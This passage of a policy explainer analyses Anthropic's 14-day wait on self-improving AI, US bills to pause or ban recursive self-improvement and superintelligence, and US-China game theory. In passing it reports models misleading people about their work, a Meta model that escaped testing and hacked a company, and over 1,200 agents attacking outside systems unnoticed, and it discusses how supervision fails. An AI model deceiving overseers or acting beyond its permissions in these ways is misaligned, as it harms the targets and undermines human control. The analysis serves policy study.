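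| Working time and feedback | No wait | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, a = 0.01 per day | 104 days | 110 days | 143 days |
| 10 days, a = 0.01 per day | 76 days | 84 days | 122 days |
| 10 days, a = 0.1 per day | 12 days | 18 days | 40 days |

In the second row, a 14-day wait increases the doubling time by only 11 percent, although under the earlier formula it removed 58 percent of cycles. The effect is smaller because older models keep working here, and capability changes so little in 14 days that they are almost as good as the newest. In the last row, the feedback is ten times as strong, so a 14-day-old model is well out of date and the same wait increases the doubling time by 45 percent.

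*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a fuller model, in which progress also gets harder as capability advances and some progress would occur without any feedback. It asks what happens to a small extra gain in capability, ξ, on top of the expected path:

ξ′(t) = −vσ · ξ(t) + vg · ξ(t − τ)

Here v is the current pace of progress, σ is how quickly further progress gets harder, and g is how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity, after losses along the way. If progress never got harder, σ would be zero and this would be the simple equation with a = vg. When σ is positive, the outcome depends on the ratio

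R = g / σ

The extra gain grows from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The simple equation always produces growth because it leaves out σ.

The delay does not appear in R, so in this model a waiting period can't turn a self-amplifying process into one that fades. It does limit how fast the amplification can go, because the growth rate of ξ stays below ln(R)/τ even if a company increases its research effort without limit. When R is 2, the extra gain can double at most once every τ days. For a 10-day cycle, that means at most once every 10 days with no wait, 24 days with Anthropic's wait and 100 days with a 90-day wait.

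Amplification may also end without any rule. The paper considers a research approach that can raise capability only up to a limit X, and sets σ = β/(X − x), where β is a positive constant. As x approaches X, progress gets so hard that R falls below 1, although a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit. A wait would then stretch out the period of fast growth, giving people more time to react.

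Outsiders cannot easily tell whether R has passed 1. A company can make fast progress by spending more while R stays below 1, and a process that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress at first. Estimating R would require measuring feedback and difficulty over several development cycles. A legislature can impose a waiting period without these measurements, but it would need them to know how long the wait should be. The paper describes its simulations as conditional demonstrations, not forecasts.

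### Whether the wait is long enough

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop development altogether, calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, the 14-day rule would delay that system by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He assumes, in the rule's favour, that no progress occurs during the waits. On the same assumptions, the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

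Fourteen days also looks short against Amodei's earlier estimate of the time needed. In September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one extra year takes 26 waits of 14 days or about four of 90 days. If each cycle also includes 60 days of work, gaining that year takes more than five years with 14-day waits and about 20 months with 90-day waits.

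Amodei replies that the rule is a "first small step", and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. This is a fair description of what the rule does, but the wait is also supposed to give people time to examine the model, and 14 days is probably too short for that. METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit inside a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

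Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks even the longer waits are "too fast". Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The delay equation partly supports him, since a fixed wait slows exponential growth but doesn't end it. But the agency could lengthen the wait, and a wait that grew as models improved would slow progress more.

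### The case for a ban instead

Other critics reject a speed limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligence, say slowing down is not enough when the danger is a cliff. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

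thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The question is a good one because it separates two of Amodei's reasons. If his main concern is that rivals would overtake a company or country that paused, a pause that bound everyone would remove it. If he thinks the benefits justify continuing in any case, it would not.

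Common Dreams also reports a different objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so regulating models one at a time would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for the testing and pacing principles, which require somebody to decide that a model is safe enough to proceed. It is less of a problem for the waiting period, which requires no such decision, unless companies or officials started treating day 15 as evidence of safety.

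### Who benefits, and who regulates the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier laboratories favour companies that can afford "armies of lawyers". He thinks the established companies would write the rules and then shut out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, had raised a similar concern after Amodei's first essay, warning that it could look like "moat digging" when AI companies seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*.

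Amodei's proposal exempts companies far from the frontier, which protects most small developers. Tech Trenches replies that a laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. This objection is convincing for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost about as much for a small company as for a large one. For the waiting period, the effect depends on what "significantly greater capabilities" means in the coverage rule. If it means greater than those of any existing model, only the leader has to wait, and its competitors can catch up in the meantime. If it means greater than those of the company's own previous model, a laboratory that is catching up has to wait too.

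Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. An agency that decides how long the wait lasts could extend it to punish a company, or decline to extend it as a favor to one. Amodei's proposal would limit the damage from a weak agency, since states could pass stricter rules and injured people could still sue, but it would do less about an agency that abused its power. Congress could set a maximum extension and require the agency to publish its reasons, but a maximum would also restrict an agency with a good reason to wait longer.

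### Rivals who do not wait

Anthropic's rule applies only to Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months.

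These gaps help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and proposed up to 90 for everyone. With 60 days of work per cycle, a company that waits 14 days each time spends 69 days a year waiting, and one that waits 90 days spends 219. A company that waited alone could lose a lead of a few months within a year. The actual delay would be smaller because the company could keep using older models, but a delay on this scale makes Amodei's preference for a law understandable. Häggström answers that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

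A US law would not bind Chinese companies, and 219 days is within the range that Amodei gives for the US lead. He proposes to protect the lead mainly through tighter export controls. Thezvi agrees that the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If both are right, the wait depends partly on controls that do not govern AI research inside the companies.

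Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top" to get other companies to follow one that waits alone. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. This may work for practices with few drawbacks, but it is less likely to work for a waiting period, whose main drawback is falling behind competitors.

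*Recursive Criticality* identifies a further limit on what one company can achieve. Improvements spread between companies through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs, so an industry can be self-amplifying even if no single company is. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own feedback, and improvements at the other company add 0.5. Their combined R is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above 1. If only one company waits, its wait doesn't delay improvements that start and stay inside the other.

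### Who checks the 14 days

According to Tech Trenches, the essay includes no commitment to check the 14-day wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish the records. The blogger compares the rule to written instructions for a coding agent, which the agent can ignore unless software enforces them. Amodei concedes the general point, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

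Checking compliance would be fairly simple by the standards of AI regulation. An inspector would need the date training ended and a log of every job that ran on the new model. Anthropic could also block access for capability teams until day 15, which would make accidental breaches less likely. The exempt jobs would take the most work to check, because the inspector would have to read enough of each to decide whether it was safety research. Embedded evaluators could do this if they saw the logs, although thezvi doubts that companies are giving them the full access they promised.

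Anthropic has much more influence in Washington than its critics, so whether the longer wait becomes law depends partly on the company. Tech Trenches notes that the essay cites no bill text and names no sponsor or committee for the speed limit. In October, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill that would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise that part.

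Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the institute LawAI, agrees with many of the essay's proposals but says this was the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. He predicts the company will keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei says he intends to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. To test who is right, Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

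## Two US bills that would bar development until federal rules exist

Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait a set number of days before using a new model to help build the next one. Two bills from members of Congress would instead bar certain kinds of AI development until the federal government had set up an agency and written safety rules, however long that took.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

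Sanders introduced this bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the head of the department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one.

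After the pause, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions.

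The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard reports that the bill would also restrict systems that could help create such AI.

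People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would risk a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

### Compute as a coverage rule

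A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the pause would not cover it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the pause would.

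Which models count as advanced depends heavily on the threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier bill in the US Congress, defined an advanced system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold ten times as high. Neither model in the example would count as advanced under that definition.

A compute threshold also applies regardless of who does the research, so it would stop a large training run designed entirely by people as well as one designed by a model alone. The pause is therefore much broader than a rule about self-improvement. It also prevents one kind of route substitution, because a laboratory could not get permission for a large run by handing the research back to people.

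Work could still move to smaller models. Suppose a company uses an already released model, trained with far more compute than the threshold, to write training data for a new model with 20 billion parameters. Training the new model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold. Regulators could close this gap by counting some of the larger model's compute, but they would have to decide how much. Companies could also use the pause to test better training methods on small models, then apply them to large ones when it ended, so progress could be unusually fast afterwards.

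The yearly adjustment to the threshold would probably require measuring capability. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match an old 10²⁵-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. To keep covering equally capable models, the department would have to lower the threshold by the same factor, which it could work out only by comparing what models can do. It could instead adjust the threshold mechanically, for example to cover the 20 largest training runs of the previous year, but then the rule would track the amount of compute used rather than danger.

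### What would end the pause

The conditions for ending the pause concern only the government. An official could check whether the department had filled its posts and published its rules without knowing anything about the models. In this respect, the pause is a readiness control, although it uses compute as a proxy for capability to determine what it covers.

These conditions are still open to dispute and manipulation. If the department had 400 posts and 390 employees, a company might argue that it was staffed well enough, while an opponent of AI development could prolong the pause by blocking the last ten appointments. Congress could also prolong it by refusing to fund the department. A president who wanted to end the pause could quickly fill the posts with people who would write weak rules. The bill's advisory board of scientists might make that harder, but the quality of the rules would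 be much more difficult to enforce than their existence.

The end of the pause would therefore mean only that a regulator existed. The department would consider whether a particular model was safe to develop when it reviewed the company's plans, and it would usually need to judge what the planned system might be able to do. The pause postpones capability assessment until there is a public body to carry it out. This is an advantage over leaving the assessment to the developer, but it doesn't make the assessment any easier.

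A ban on all modification could also block repairs. If a company found during the pause that a released model helped users design weapons, it might be unable to retrain the model to refuse. According to the press release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors want such repairs. But the department would not exist at the start of the pause, so the bill would need an exception for urgent fixes or a temporary official who could approve them.

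### The permanent ban

The definition of superintelligence requires a direct judgement of capability, and its wording has already changed. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from before the bill's introduction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. It also leaves out easily modified systems, so a developer could stay outside the narrower definition by leaving the last stage of training unfinished.

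The newer wording still doesn't specify which people the system has to exceed. Suppose officials test a model in 100 domains, and it does better than the typical adult in 80 and the best specialist in 30. The ban applies if the comparison is with the typical adult, but not if it is with the best specialist. Officials would also have to choose the domains, and a list with more physical or social skills would give a different result from a list of academic subjects.

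The second part of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is even harder to assess because nobody can test it directly. Regulators would have to infer it from narrower tests, such as attacks on simulated computer networks, and do so early, because the bill bans developing superintelligence as well as deploying it. The forecast also matters for individuals because the bill carries criminal penalties. A prosecutor would usually show recklessness by proving that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which would be difficult if experts disagreed about what a training run was likely to produce.

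The ban on precursor traits may apply much sooner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release supports this objection, saying that models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and "automate research to build smarter AI". Casar also says the bill would "immediately halt" certain capabilities, including the capacity for AI, instead of humans, to develop new AI. If that is the aim, the bill is meant to cover current systems.

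Reason's objection is more serious for the vaguer traits. Most capable language models sometimes mislead people about what they have done, and most coding agents can edit the instructions they run on. A ban could therefore cover nearly every advanced system unless it set a minimum level for each trait. To apply those levels, officials would need to measure how often a model deceives people or how much of itself it can change.

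### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, supports the Sanders–Casar bill and has also planned his own. The public details come from a summary he gave to CNBC. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* on 29 September that Khanna intended to introduce the bill and that her publication, The Next Web, had not seen it. The published accounts cite no bill number or text, so it is unclear whether he has introduced it since.

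According to the summary, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal guardrails existed and an agency had approved the activity.

Khanna's bill is stricter than the Sanders–Casar pause in one way. Publishing rules would end that pause for every developer, though each would then need approval for its own systems. Khanna's bill would ban self-improvement until the agency approved it, so the agency could keep the ban in force indefinitely by approving nothing. The agency could refuse approval without assessing capability, though granting it would probably require an assessment.

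The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license their training and deployment, and place auditors inside the companies. It would also set standards for test environments and kill switches, and regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment and anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system could face criminal penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

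If the final text covered only those four companies, officials could apply it without measuring anything. But a list of names goes out of date and can omit important developers. This list omits Meta, although MeriTalk reports that Meta acknowledged one of its models had reached the internet after a testing error and hacked another company.

Banned changes to shutdown and containment controls are easy to identify. These controls are usually software on particular machines, so an inspector can check access logs for changes and find out who or what made them. Changes to "core objectives" are harder to identify because a model has no file that lists its objectives. Suppose an agent edits its instructions so that it no longer asks permission before deleting old files. Inspectors might disagree about whether this changes its objectives or only how it pursues them.

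### Defining recursive self-improvement in law

Khanna's ban names a development route, so everything depends on how the final text defines that route. Politicians, companies and lawyers already use several definitions:

| Source | Recursive self-improvement means | What an official would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna | AI that people no longer train and that can train itself | Who does the training |
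| Casar | Models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input | Whether a person contributed, and whether the new version is better |
| Anthropic | A system is capable of designing and developing its successor fully autonomously | What the system could do, even if nobody has used it that way |
| A legal article | AI autonomously builds successive generations of more powerful AI, at ever faster speeds | Autonomy, capability and acceleration |

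Khanna gave his definition in a television interview, reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Casar's definition is in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, and Harvard Gazette quotes Anthropic's. The legal article is National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*.

These differences affect whether the ban would apply to anything now. Khanna says the technology he wants to ban isn't available yet, and that governments should act before companies can build it. The National Law Review article says RSI has begun to emerge across the industry, and cites the growing share of research that AI leads at one developer. Both could be right, because AI development can become more automated before any model can train itself without people. A court would need to know whether Congress had banned that growing automation or models training themselves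 without people.

The word "improvement" is also hard to define. Zittrain asks in his Harvard Gazette interview how anyone would know what counts as "better", and suggests that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition. If a law banned only self-improvement, a developer could argue that its new model was merely different, and an official would have to compare the two models to prove otherwise. Congress could avoid this by banning a model from training any successor without supervision, whether or not the successor is better.

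A company could also easily get around the word "self" by having two models each train the next version of the other. Neither would train its own successor, but the pair would improve just as a single self-training model would. A rule about "any AI system" training "any other AI system" would cover the pair, but it would also cover a student's program that automatically trains a tiny image classifier. It would therefore need an exception for small systems, perhaps based on compute.

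Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and works at OpenAI, worries that broad rules would outlaw ordinary uses of AI in research. A law against AI contributing to better AI would ban both what he calls weak recursion, where people still direct the work, and strong recursion, where they don't. A researcher who used a chatbot to find a mistake in training code would break such a law.

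Much of the burden of a broad rule would fall on OpenAI, Ball's employer, so the company has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound regardless. The sponsors' descriptions mostly avoid the problem, since Casar's applies only when no person contributes and Khanna's only when people no longer do the training. The danger is that the final wording will be broader than these descriptions, especially in provisions about systems that "could help create" superintelligence.

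A narrow definition carries the opposite risk. If any human input exempts a project from the ban, a company could automate 99 of every 100 research decisions and have a person make the last one. Development would be nearly as fast as in strong recursion, and the person might understand very little of it.

### Three activities under both bills

Three cases illustrate the difference between weak and strong recursion. In the first, an engineer asks a coding model to fix a program that will train the next model. In the second, agents design and run experiments overnight, and a researcher reviews the results and decides which changes to use. In the third, a model chooses the data, writes the code and trains its successor with nobody supervising.

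| Rule | Engineer with a coding model | Agents under review | Unsupervised training of a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar pause | Allowed, but nobody could use the program for a run of 10²⁵ operations or more | Allowed if the experiments are small and don't modify a covered system | Barred at 10²⁵ operations or more, allowed below |
| Sanders–Casar ban on precursor traits | Depends on what the coding model can do | Depends on what the agents can do | Barred if the model's ability to do this counts as a precursor trait |
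| Khanna's ban, if RSI means training without people | Allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Khanna's ban, if RSI means AI contributing to better AI | Barred | Barred | Barred |

The first row assumes that the engineer and the agents use models already on the market. If they use an unreleased model above the threshold, the result depends on whether "deployed" includes use inside the company. If it doesn't, a company could use such a model throughout the pause to plan the next one.

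The pause would also permit the third activity if the successor were small enough, though the sponsors seem to fear that activity most. Their ban on precursor traits might fill this gap, but only after someone had shown that the model had the trait. Khanna's bill deals with unsupervised training more directly, because officials could establish from a company's records that no person had taken part, without measuring the model's capability.

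The second activity is the hardest to classify, because "review" can mean only a brief look. If agents run 200 experiments overnight and a researcher spends eight hours on the results, each experiment gets 2.4 minutes, but if they run 2,000, each gets about 14 seconds. The researcher signs off in both cases, but is much less likely to notice a subtle fault when there are 2,000.

The National Law Review article suggests using financial regulation as a model, since it has long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they deploy. Congress could require a named person to approve certain decisions, such as starting a large training run, changing a grader or using a new model in research. An inspector could check records of those decisions without defining RSI. This would prevent development with no supervisor, but it would not ensure that supervisors understood what they approved.

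The same article shows how supervision can fail. During the July attack on outside systems by more than 1,200 agents, no agent alerted a researcher, and the developer didn't detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking it. People had set up the test that the agents were part of, so a rule based only on human involvement would probably have classified it as supervised.

### The case for a broad rule

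Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic.

If harm on that scale is a realistic possibility, drafting a rule too narrowly is worse than drafting it too broadly, because a narrow rule might permit an irreversible disaster, while a broad one delays useful research, perhaps by years. This supports drawing the line well before strong recursion, particularly because outsiders may find it hard to tell when a laboratory has reached that stage. The argument is weaker if the delay itself causes many deaths, for example by holding back new medicines, or if it lets a less careful country take the lead.

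Casar objects to letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders' office went further in September, saying that AI companies had promised to pause if their technology became unsafe but had taken no meaningful steps to back this up. That was an overstatement even then, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. But OpenAI itself chose when to stop and when to resume, which supports Casar's objection.

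Some people who build these systems agree with the sponsors. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, who thinks that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another supporter, Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Neither statement addresses whether 10²⁵ operations is the right threshold.

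Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Both bills would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the Sanders–Casar pause would take effect without one.

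A third proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would measure self-improvement but not gate it. As the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, the bill would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask companies for their estimates of how much work they complete without human review, and for the method behind those estimates. Tests before a model's release would cover its ability to do AI research autonomously. This information would help Congress define a gate, since the share of work completed without human review is close to what separates weak recursion from strong.

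### Prospects after the November elections

The Los Angeles Times reported in September that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs, and Khanna would have to introduce or reintroduce his.

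Casar and Sanders want their bill to be a top priority if Democrats control both chambers. The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor of the bill, has called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". A Democratic majority in either chamber could hold hearings on the bills and bring them to a vote there. The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate before it can pass a bill, so the sponsors would almost certainly need Republican support.

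The bills would also need the support of President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, while both bills would require companies to get federal approval. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, prefer voluntary guardrails. Congress could override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so neither bill is likely to become law while Trump is in office unless he changes his mind.

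A serious incident or an agreement with China could change the bills' prospects. Otherwise, they are more likely to influence the 2028 presidential campaign than to become law. Several possible candidates have already published plans to regulate AI. The next president takes office in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

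## A pause on self-improvement between states, and how it could be checked

Neither of the two bills in Congress would bind a laboratory in China, so their sponsors also want an international agreement. Khanna has described one as five principles for a treaty between the United States and China. He first listed them at a shadow hearing, an unofficial hearing that the minority party holds, and repeated them in early December 2026, according to IANS:

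- a global pause on RSI
- a global pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that exceeds human capabilities
- mandatory kill switches
- mandatory auditing
- verification that Beijing follows the rules

The pause on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would close a development route, while the pause on AGI would require a capability assessment, as would the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence. Kill switches, audits and verification are ways to enforce the two pauses. The list includes no condition for ending either pause.

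Agreeing on conditions for ending a pause could be difficult. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an October event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person dropped out because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including that cyber vulnerabilities be fixed, that people understand how to align far more advanced systems, and that the resulting AI not take over most of the universe with space probes.

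Conitzer thinks the group disagreed because its members imagined different outcomes, including a more skilful version of today's AI, AI that runs its own factories and robots, and AI whose reasoning people could not follow at all. Better network security would help against a skilful hacker but do little about an AI that nobody understands. Two governments would have to agree on which danger they were guarding against before they could agree on what should end a pause.

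### What companies and governments have supported

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It mainly asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

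In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues suggest specifying thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. This version of pacing depends on capability assessment from the start. Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that its benefits would outweigh its downsides, so they recommend preparing for it without yet committing to it.

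The governments have agreed to much less. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks, and Axios reported that the United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. According to Bill's post *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* on the newsletter Sinocism, officials had already held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later the two countries' presidents affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

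Neither leader has accepted binding rules, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly where it was, and that China took the same position. He more likely meant that he wanted no new rules, since he has resisted most regulation, but the statement could also describe a freeze on the technology.

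Khanna concedes that a treaty is unlikely while Trump is president. In the meantime, he wants American and Chinese experts to recommend safety measures and ways to check compliance. In December he named three things the two countries could do sooner: stop their companies' models from automating cyberattacks, restrict access to advanced biology models, and stop AGI. The first two are narrower than the treaty, but stopping AGI is one of the treaty's hardest parts.

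### A game with two players and one button

People often describe the race to self-improving AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests this with a simple game. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1, and the other party's RSI brings it no benefit. Each RSI project also does expected damage r to both parties. If the risks add up, one party's payoffs are:

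| | Other party starts | Other party holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This party starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| This party holds back | −r | 0 |

Whatever the other party does, starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − r, so each party starts if r is below 1 and holds back if r is above 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is a loss when r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

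When r = 3/4, for example, both parties start and each ends up with −1/2, although each would get 0 if neither started. When r = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2. When r = 3/2, neither wants to start, because RSI would do more harm than good even to the party that started it.

The result changes if the risks don't add up. Suppose that either all RSI projects end in disaster or none do, so a second project adds no danger. If both parties start, each then gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. With r = 3/2, the payoffs are:

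| | Other party starts | Other party holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This party starts | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| This party holds back | −3/2 | 0 |

This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. If both hold back, a party that started would see its payoff fall from 0 to −1/2. If both start, a party that stopped would see its payoff fall from −1/2 to −3/2, because it would lose the benefit and still face the danger. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who light candles in a house that may be highly flammable. Each may as well enjoy the candles if the other is lighting them anyway. He suggests that both might end up lighting them out of habit, after years of burning smaller, safer candles.

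The most important assumption is therefore how much danger a second project adds. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. If r = 3/2 and a second project adds a fraction s of that damage, joining a rival who has already started brings a benefit of 1 and damage of 1.5s, so it is worthwhile only if s is below 2/3. The fraction is low if every project would fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in their shared alignment methods, and higher if the main danger is separate accidents at separate laboratories.

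Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In Conitzer's game, this is true without further conditions only if r is above 1 and the risks add up. If r is above 1 but the risks don't add up, restraint is rational only for a state that is sufficiently confident its rival will hold back.

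### What a treaty has to do in each case

Conitzer's payoffs can also be used to work out how confident a state has to be. In the stag hunt with r = 3/2, starting always gives −1/2. If the rival starts with probability p, holding back gives −1.5p, which is better than −1/2 when p is below 1/3. In general, holding back is better when

p < 1 − 1/r

If r = 10, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 90 percent likely to start. The more dangerous both sides believe RSI to be, the less they need to trust each other. Verification helps by giving each side evidence that the other has held back.

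In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance isn't enough, because with r = 3/4 a party gains 1/4 by starting even if it is certain that the other will hold back. A treaty would have to make the expected penalty for cheating greater than 1/4. If inspectors caught half of all breaches, the penalty for each one caught would have to be more than 1/2, or half the benefit of RSI itself.

The two sides are equals in the game, but the United States and China aren't. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Suppose that being locked into second place lowers China's payoff by c. In the stag hunt with r = 3/2, China would prefer to start alone if c were above 1/2, however well inspectors verified that American companies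 had stopped. A threat that made refusing the deal worse for China could change this, as could terms that made second place less permanent.

Conitzer's button is also a simplification, because RSI may not begin at one clear moment. He says governments could create one by defining a red line. They would first need a shared definition of RSI, which even the leading companies lack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

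Like a domestic ban, a treaty would need an exception for small systems, because ordinary users can already get AI to train AI. Conitzer used a single prompt to get an AI system to train a language model from scratch, though the model was not very good. When he asked the system to improve it, the system tried a range of changes, apparently with some success.

### What an inspector could observe

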